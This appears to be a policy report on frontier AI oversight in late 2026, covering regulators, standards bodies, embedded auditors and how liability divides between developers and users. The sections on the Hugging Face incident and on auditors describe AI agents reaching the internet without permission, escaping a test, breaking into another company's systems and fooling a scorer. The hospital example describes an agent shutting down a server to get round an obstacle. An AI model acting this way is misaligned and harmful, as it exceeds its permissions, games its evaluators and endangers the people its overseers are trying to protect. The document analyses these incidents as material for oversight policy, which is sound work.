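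Regulators can make little use of their expertise without access to the models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September 2026. The EU can now compel access, but it has to use that power. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties still rely on what developers declare about themselves. Unannounced checks on a few of those declarations each year would make the rest more reliable.

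California and the EU decide which models are risky by how much computing power was used to train them, so a developer that trained more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. This would also cover their internal work, but it could miss a small company with one very dangerous model.

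Regulators are also slow. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models for two years. The letter to Anthropic shows that a government can act within a day, but also that acting so quickly can go wrong. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants tools between inaction and a shutdown, which the EU's ladder already provides. Conner suggests that Congress could let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Officials could then act immediately but would have to justify the restriction soon afterwards.

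Political control is harder to deal with, because a government that can block a dangerous model can also block one made by a critic. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract when it sent the letter. Conner imagines officials giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, warns that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. These are good reasons to require a regulator to publish its criteria, explain its decisions in writing and allow appeals to a court. Going without a regulator would not prevent political control, since the administration blocked the models without one.

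Finally, large firms may capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. The $500 million thresholds partly address this concern by sparing the startups that burdensome rules would hurt most.

The federal framework's secrecy is a bigger danger than its strictness. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out. Publishing everything except the classified tests would remove much of the big companies' advantage.

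Companies can also capture a government by keeping it weak. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute phone calls stopped Trump from signing an earlier version of the June order in May, even though that version already disclaimed any mandatory authority. Companies can more easily influence one president this way than change a statute and sway a court and several state attorneys general at once.

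### The regimes compared

Penalties vary widely in size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, less than the company's revenue for one hour. If the government switched off models that bring in half its revenue, the company would lose about $250 million in 18 days, nearly as much as the largest EU fine, even without a finding that it had broken a rule.

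The table covers the position in early December 2026. It leaves out the White House Accord, which no regulator enforces.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with stricter duties for systemic risk | Document models; for systemic risk, also test, reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
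| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Emergency services office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly developers above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
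| US executive order | Models above a classified threshold | None; early access is voluntary | National Security Agency and other agencies | None in the order |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Obtain a licence before any foreigner uses them | Commerce Department | Loss of the right to offer the models to foreigners; penalties under export law |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (not law) | Developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and manage catastrophic risk | Federal government and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day |
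| China, algorithm and generative AI rules | Companies offering these services to the public | Take "primary responsibility"; assess security and file details if the service could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Small fines; suspension of the service |

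## What standards bodies and outside auditors can do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and reduce serious risks, but a regulator can't check compliance without deciding what a good test is. Standards bodies try to settle such details, and outside auditors check whether companies have followed the standards. So far, no standards body has agreed on when a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

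### From a draft to a certificate

Suppose some experts want every AI developer to test whether its model could shut down a hospital's network. They could try to put this requirement into an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes AI standards in a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

1. Proposal. A country's national standards body usually proposes the work, and the committee's members vote on whether to start.
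2. Drafting. Countries nominate experts to write the text. Many of them work for technology companies, which can afford to send staff to meetings for years. The experts aim for consensus, which ISO defines partly as the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Companies that keep objecting to the hospital test could therefore get it weakened into a duty to think about such tests.
3. Voting. Each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of them support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.
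4. Certification. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification firm. The firm's auditors read the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.
5. Legal effect. An ISO standard has none by itself. It becomes binding if a law or contract requires it, and a court may treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

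The best-known AI standard to come out of this process is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including a policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by managers. Many safety frameworks leave out internal audit, so certification could fill that gap.

A company with an unsafe model can still meet a management standard, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and the auditor checks whether it applied them. For example, a developer could decide to accept a model that helps one attacker in a hundred, test the model, record the result and release it. The developer may then have done everything the standard requires.

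Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Eighteen months later it disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions. The auditors had certified the company's management, not the behaviour of models it had yet to build, so the disclosure doesn't mean they made a mistake.

### European standards and NIST

In Europe, a standard can have more legal force. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

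The joint committee doing this work, JTC 21, missed its original deadline of April 2025. Its first draft standard for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The committee wrote its own text partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's goals, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC then let drafts skip a final vote and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI.

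JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. They apply to a frontier model only when a business builds it into such a product. The voluntary Code of Practice covers the models themselves. For most high-risk uses, the developer may assess its own compliance without outside certification.

In the United States, NIST writes guidance but can't fine anyone. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests leading models, usually by agreement with the developer. In September 2025, CAISI reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it chose for comparison. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in American models doing better, but its work shows that a government body can test frontier models and publish results that can be compared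 across models.

| Work | Does it reach frontier models? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | It covers how their developers are managed, but sets no limit on what a model may do | None by itself |
| JTC 21's standards | Only as part of a high-risk product | Presumed compliance with the AI Act, once the Commission accepts them |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, as general advice | None by itself |
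| CAISI's tests | Yes, if the model is public or the developer agrees | None, and there is no pass mark |

### Why agreed tests are hard to write

An ISO standard typically takes about three years, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed standards for AI can be harmful because they go out of date quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and became able to handle and create images. A standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do.

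New software around a model can also make it more capable. In early 2023, programmers created AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this. In the hospital test, a model that fails to break into the network by itself might succeed with better tools, so a standard would have to specify the tools as well as the task.

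If a test is published, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then only show that the model has seen them before. Published questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also help attackers. Keeping the test secret avoids both problems but makes it harder for other experts to check whether the test is any good.

Agreeing on how to test is probably easier than agreeing on one permanent test. A standard could specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, what tools they must give it, and what they must record. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole development process. For example, before training a model, a company could write down what it expects the model to be able to do. An auditor could later compare the prediction with the result, and a model much more capable than expected would be a warning even if it passed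 every test.

They propose a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date, with the public and other affected groups involved. They doubt that an industry-led body would be credible, which would count against the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Like an ISO committee, the proposed board would face the difficulties of deciding who gets a seat and how to settle disagreements, but it could revise a test in weeks if its members agreed to work that way.

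### How much an auditor can see

Even a well-designed audit depends on how much access the auditor has. SaferAI graded safety frameworks using only public documents. An auditor can also test a finished model, read internal records, or work inside the company.

METR had limited access when it checked Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It could use the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR had more access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, when it read internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key staff.

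Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, hopes to be hired for embedded evaluations, but its point about timing is correct regardless.

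The table shows what each kind of auditor could miss if an agent escaped during training and probed a hospital's network.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor sees | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | What the company chose to publish | The whole incident |
| Testing the finished model | The model's answers and actions in tests | Anything that happened during training |
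| Reviewing internal documents and interviewing staff | What the company hands over and what staff mention | Records nobody offered |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal tools, records and staff over several months | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Inspection by a regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Problems its staff don't know to look for |

Deeper access increases security risk because each outsider with access to a company's systems is another person an attacker could target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Good security can reduce this risk. OpenAI, for example, requires its evaluators to work in a secure environment on its premises.

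### What embedded evaluators have done

The outside evaluators Amodei promised to let into Anthropic are called embedded evaluators because they have continuing access similar to an employee's. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.

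Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture first. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

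On 5 November, METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, so the study can't be credited entirely to the new programme. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

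The evaluators also found that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement may have been true, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

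METR is evidently willing to contradict Anthropic, the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

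OpenAI has partly followed Anthropic. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may be able to see material including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

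Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess specific claims, such as the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. This is a sensible approach to an audit, because a single counterexample would disprove such a claim. But the evaluators can find counterexamples only where they are allowed to look. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If the evaluators can examine only that part, they can't confirm that the claims hold elsewhere.

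A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could discourage the employees with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

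Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its promises under the Accord. The Accord's reported terms don't require giving auditors employee-like access, so the other signatories could meet their December deadline with a much shallower audit than the one METR did at Anthropic.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study, although it used Anthropic's models for free. Its money comes from elsewhere, and it said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That should let it hire more people and refuse work on bad terms.

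Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic says that money from a shared pool or a government would be better, but that no such system exists yet. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

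Accenture's size offers some protection against financial dependence on Anthropic. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Enron's fees were also less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, and they mattered a great deal to the office that served Enron. The Accenture team inside Anthropic may likewise depend on this client much more than Accenture as a whole does.

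Gyges argues that METR isn't independent either, because some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But few people know enough to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know each other. Disclosing these ties, as METR does, is a reasonable start. Evaluators could also keep staff off audits of companies where they have close friends.

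A more serious problem is that each company chose its own evaluators and can dismiss them. Goodfire, for example, may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its role there is more like a contractor's than an auditor's. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The companies' evaluators may publish their conclusions, within limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason than embarrassment, especially in a study of how AI speeds up AI research,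 but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

In its work at OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which at least lets readers see when an audit was too narrow. A neutral official with access to the full report could settle disputes about what to remove, so that the company wouldn't decide which evidence against it the public may see.

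### Private regulators in competition

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private auditors a much larger role through what they call regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and method, so they would have a reason to invent better tests than a government department might.

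For instance, the government could set a limit on how often attackers use a model to break into hospitals. One private regulator might require filters, while another might require identity checks on customers. The government would compare the results and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit. This could work for attacks that happen often enough to measure. It is much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because reckless and careful regulators would have the same record until one happened.

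The market would also be small. If six developers shared three private regulators equally, each regulator would have two clients, and the risk of losing half its business would make it hard to be strict with either.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that met a high standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer. If a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, a patient's family would have no claim against the developer. If the developer's own agent escaped from a test and did the same damage, the family could still sue, because the protection covers only misuse by users.

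Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers generally aren't liable for their customers' crimes. He also argues, fairly, that judges and juries are poorly placed to write safety standards, and that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse to attack hospitals, while a phone company can't easily stop a fraudster's call without listening to everyone's. Removing liability for misuse therefore gives up a useful incentive, which the certificate has to replace.

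The effect of Ball's alternative to lawsuits, which would protect certified developers from misuse claims, depends partly on how strict the certifiers are. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $50 million a year. Meeting a strict certifier's requirements would cost $80 million a year, meeting a lenient certifier's would cost $10 million, and either certificate would remove the claims. The developer would choose the lenient certifier and save $40 million a year. If only the strict certifier existed, the developer would not seek certification, because it would cost $30 million a year more than it saved. It would do so only if it expected claims of more than $80 million a year, so Ball's alternative works best where the threat of lawsuits is strong.

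Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. For example, the government could withdraw a lenient body's authorisation, though it would need enough experts of its own to recognise leniency.

An experiment with pollution audits suggests that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it was not. Economists including Esther Duflo worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

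An AI model is much harder to check than a smokestack, where a second inspector can measure the same smoke. But AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest, and a fund paid for by all the frontier developers could remove much of it. Assigning auditors at random would be harder to combine with Ball's scheme or with regulatory markets, because developers could no longer choose the body with the best methods. It would also stop them from choosing the most lenient one, which probably matters more than competition among auditors when there are so few developers.

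## How duties divide between model makers, businesses and users

An auditor inside a frontier developer can see how the company trains and tests a model, but not what other businesses do with it. Many people use frontier models through products that downstream developers have built on them. The buyer of such a product may be a third company whose staff have never heard of the frontier developer.

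### From the model to the hospital ward

Suppose a software firm turns a frontier model into an agent that maintains computer networks, and a hospital buys it. One night the agent can't install an update because a server is busy, so it finds a way to shut the server down. The heart monitors on two wards then stop sending data to the nurses.

| | Can know | Can change | Can check |
|---|---|---|---|
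| Frontier developer | That the model tends to look for ways round an obstacle | The model's training and built-in safeguards, and who gets access | The model in general tests, but not in this hospital |
| Software firm | Which permissions the agent needs | Those permissions, and which actions need a person's approval | The finished agent on a test network |
| Hospital | Which machines must never go offline | Where and when the agent may work | What the agent does on the hospital's network |
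| Technician on duty | What they asked the agent to do | Whether to approve an action or stop the agent | Whether the result looks right |

Any of the three companies could have prevented this failure, but none of them had all the facts. The frontier developer didn't know the server existed, and the hospital couldn't know about the model's tendency unless somebody told it. Companies therefore have to pass warnings about a model on to their customers and report failures to their suppliers. If the frontier developer updates the model after the sale, the software firm's tests no longer cover the version the hospital is running.

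The technician can do the least to prevent harm. Someone who has to approve a hundred actions an hour will probably stop reading them, and all three companies would benefit from blaming that person if something went wrong.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

It may seem natural to regulate the finished product, since that is what reaches the hospital. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show that this can reduce safety. Their game has a regulator, a frontier developer and a downstream developer, who move in this order:

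1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one company, both or neither.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue. The frontier developer gets a share *d*.
3. The frontier developer brings the model to a safety level *a*, which costs it *a*².
4. The downstream developer raises the product to a final level *b*, which costs it (*b* − *a*)².
5. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is *b*.

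If either company walks away, both get nothing. Safety has no upper limit here, so a level of 1 doesn't mean complete safety.

The frontier developer's profit is *db* − *a*², and the downstream developer's is (1 − *d*)*b* − (*b* − *a*)². Without rules, the frontier developer stops at *d*/2 and the downstream developer adds (1 − *d*)/2, so the product always reaches 0.5. The table applies these formulas to an equal revenue split.

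| Minimum for frontier developer | Minimum for finished product | Frontier developer's work | Downstream developer's work | Final safety | Frontier developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
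| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A legal minimum of 0.4 lowers safety from the 0.5 that the companies were already reaching. The frontier developer knows that the downstream developer must reach 0.4 whatever happens. By doing no safety work, the frontier developer saves about 0.06 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The downstream developer still makes a small profit, so it does all the work and stops at the minimum.

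With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way, while a lower one has no effect. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the frontier developer can still leave most of the work to the downstream developer. At 0.6 the downstream developer earns nothing, so it would probably demand a bigger share or leave the business.

Minimums for both companies double the safety level and raise both profits. The companies couldn't easily reach this result with a private promise. Once the frontier developer had done its 0.5, the downstream developer would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75, but only 0.25 by keeping its promise. The frontier developer would expect this and do less. A legal minimum for both makes the promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

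A game-theoretic proof shows that some weak safety rule for the downstream developer will backfire however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some. In 49,686 solved versions of a game where the companies choose performance as well as safety, rules also backfired when the minimum safety level was slightly below what the companies would choose without regulation and applied mainly to the downstream developer.

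All these results depend on the assumptions that customers pay for safety, the regulator can measure it exactly, and nobody cheats. The game also leaves out harm to strangers, so even the best result in the table may not be safe enough for the public.

The most doubtful assumption for frontier AI is that the downstream developer can make up for any work the frontier developer leaves undone. The software firm can limit its agent's permissions, but it may not be able to train out the model's habit of getting around obstacles. If the law set a minimum safety standard that no product could meet without better training, the frontier developer would have to do that training or lose the sale. A rule for downstream developers could therefore shift safety work to the frontier developer. Such a rule is more likely to backfire when either company could fix the problem, as with missing filters.

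The EU's duties on general-purpose models already apply and its duties on high-risk uses come later, so it has avoided regulating only downstream developers. In the game-theoretic model, a duty on the frontier developer alone raises safety, but the downstream developer free-rides on the other's efforts.

### Role, control, contract or joint responsibility

BSA, a trade group for software companies, wants the law to divide duties by role. Its *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* distinguishes developers, integrators that build AI into software, and deployers that use it, such as a bank looking for fraud. A developer can assess the risks of training a model, while the bank understands how its own staff use the tool. BSA wants each to take reasonable care within its role, and it supports laws that list the steps a company can take to show that it has done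 so.

BSA opposes strict liability because it could make a developer pay for a customer's mistake. It argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and people fall ill, nobody should hold the egg supplier liable. That is fair if the eggs were normal. But if the eggs were contaminated, the supplier might have prevented the illness by selling clean eggs, and the bakery might have prevented it by cooking the pies fully. The hospital failure is like the contaminated eggs case. Dividing duties by role doesn't settle who should pay when either of two companies could have prevented the harm.

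The table compares duties by role with three alternatives.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | In the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Each company, according to its place in the chain | The frontier developer tests the model, the firm tests the agent, and the hospital supervises it | One company may have several roles, and some tasks may belong to none |
| Control | Whoever could have changed what failed | It depends whether the failure lay in the training, the permissions or the choice of server | This may be clear only after the accident |
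| Contract | Whoever accepted the duty in writing | Probably the software firm, if it signed the developer's standard terms | The stronger company writes the terms |
| Joint responsibility | Every company that contributed | Patients can claim their whole loss from any of them | A rich company may pay for a poor one's carelessness |

Contracts can settle details that a legislature is unlikely to think of, such as how many days' notice a frontier developer gives before it changes a model. They are much less suitable for deciding who bears a large loss, because a small software firm has little power to negotiate with one of a handful of frontier developers. Suppose the terms limit the developer's liability to the firm's annual fees of $50,000, and injured patients win $5 million from the firm. The firm has to find the other $4.95 million or go bankrupt. The patients never signed the contract,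 so they could also sue the developer, but the terms might require the firm to reimburse whatever the developer paid.

Joint responsibility protects the patients better than separate shares do. If they lose $10 million and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the firm 40%, but the firm has only $1 million, they would recover only $7 million under separate shares. Under joint responsibility they could recover all $10 million, including $9 million from the developer. The risk of such bills would give developers a reason to check who buys their models, though a firm close to bankruptcy would still have little to lose.

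Legislators can combine rules for dividing duties. Assigning duties by role works well for telling companies in advance what to do, as does joint responsibility for compensating victims. Assigning duties by control is useful when a company steps outside its usual role, for example if a hospital retrains the model itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, set up the cybersecurity test, run the agents and monitored them, so there was no chain of companies to divide the duties between.

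OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack or notice it sooner:

- Months earlier, two employees sent the warnings that executives dismissed. Their emails complained that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to the New York Times report that Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces.
- In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious this was.
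- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided that the test could continue, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports.
- On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation. It fixed the faults it knew about, and testing resumed.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

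OpenAI could have prevented the attack more easily than anyone else. It already monitored many training runs, but not this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. But the two employees had complained about monitoring beforehand, so the need for it was already apparent. OpenAI also found that the protections in the public version of ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this kind of test.

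The board could have made sure such warnings reached it. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to employees, the president, Greg Brockman, and the security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions. People can easily dismiss a warning that criticises their own decisions if nobody else receives it. It is unclear whether the board's safety committee ever heard about the emails. OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, wants the managers replaced and the board held liable if it does nothing. The board can dismiss executives, but it would first need to establish who knew what.

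Rival companies could have shared their own experience. Anthropic and Meta said only after the attack that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. If OpenAI's staff had known in May that this could happen, they might have taken the unauthorised internet access more seriously. But the general danger was not a secret. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at the major companies.

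Three outside evaluators spent six days at OpenAI after the attack. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. A company that trained its agents only not to look for answers would have missed part of the problem.

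But METR looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation. It could therefore explain why the agents attacked, but not why OpenAI had let the test continue. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR said that every important removal was mentioned. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

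METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its wording, although it stands by its conclusions. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would reduce that pressure. METR has proposed that companies keep logs of such incidents and submit the worst to independent investigation.

OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that one of them had been the contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and they responded in a public letter (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Companies have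 to protect their secrets, and outsiders can't yet judge who is right, but the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about helping evaluators.

Regulators had no chance to stop the test, because OpenAI didn't need permission to run it and nobody had told them about the warning signs. They have more power now. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, including during testing. By the end of September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, so investigators have much more than one break-in to examine.

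Standards bodies could have specified in advance which tests need monitoring, who may stop a test, and who must be told about an unexplained internet connection. OpenAI has since begun writing such rules for itself, including who can approve restarting a test. It now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A standards body could turn these rules into requirements for other developers to adopt before they have an accident.

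Few of these parties could punish OpenAI. Its board can dismiss managers, Hugging Face can sue, and attorneys general can demand documents and seek penalties if the company broke the law. METR and the standards bodies can only publish, and rivals can do little more than compete for OpenAI's customers and staff.

The table shows how the main duties divide in December 2026, both inside frontier developers and along the chain to the user.

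| Task | Who acts first | Who checks | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain and monitor models in training and tests | Frontier developer | An internal team, and embedded evaluators where the company admits them | The board; courts; attorneys general, if the company broke a law |
| Respond to an employee's safety warning | The managers who receive it | A board committee, if the warning reaches it | The board |
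| Test for dangerous capabilities | Frontier developer | Outside auditors and the EU's AI Office | The AI Office; California, if the company ignores its own safety framework |
| Tell customers about a model's limits | Frontier developer | Downstream developers and the AI Office | The AI Office; courts |
| Limit what a product can do | Downstream developer | The organisation that buys it | Customers; courts |
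| Use a product within its limits | The organisation that uses it | That organisation's usual regulator, such as a hospital inspector | That regulator; courts |
| Stop a product that behaves oddly, and report it | The user | The user's employer | The employer, if the user was careless |
| Report a serious incident | Frontier developer | State and EU regulators | California and the EU, where their definitions cover the incident; New York from January 2027 |
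| Investigate a serious incident | Frontier developer, which must also preserve the records | Outside investigators, by invitation; attorneys general, by subpoena | Courts and attorneys general |
| Warn rivals about a shared weakness | The developer that finds it | Nobody outside the companies | Nobody, under any published rule |
| Write common rules for tests and containment | Standards bodies | Governments and outside experts | Regulators and courts, if they adopt the rules |
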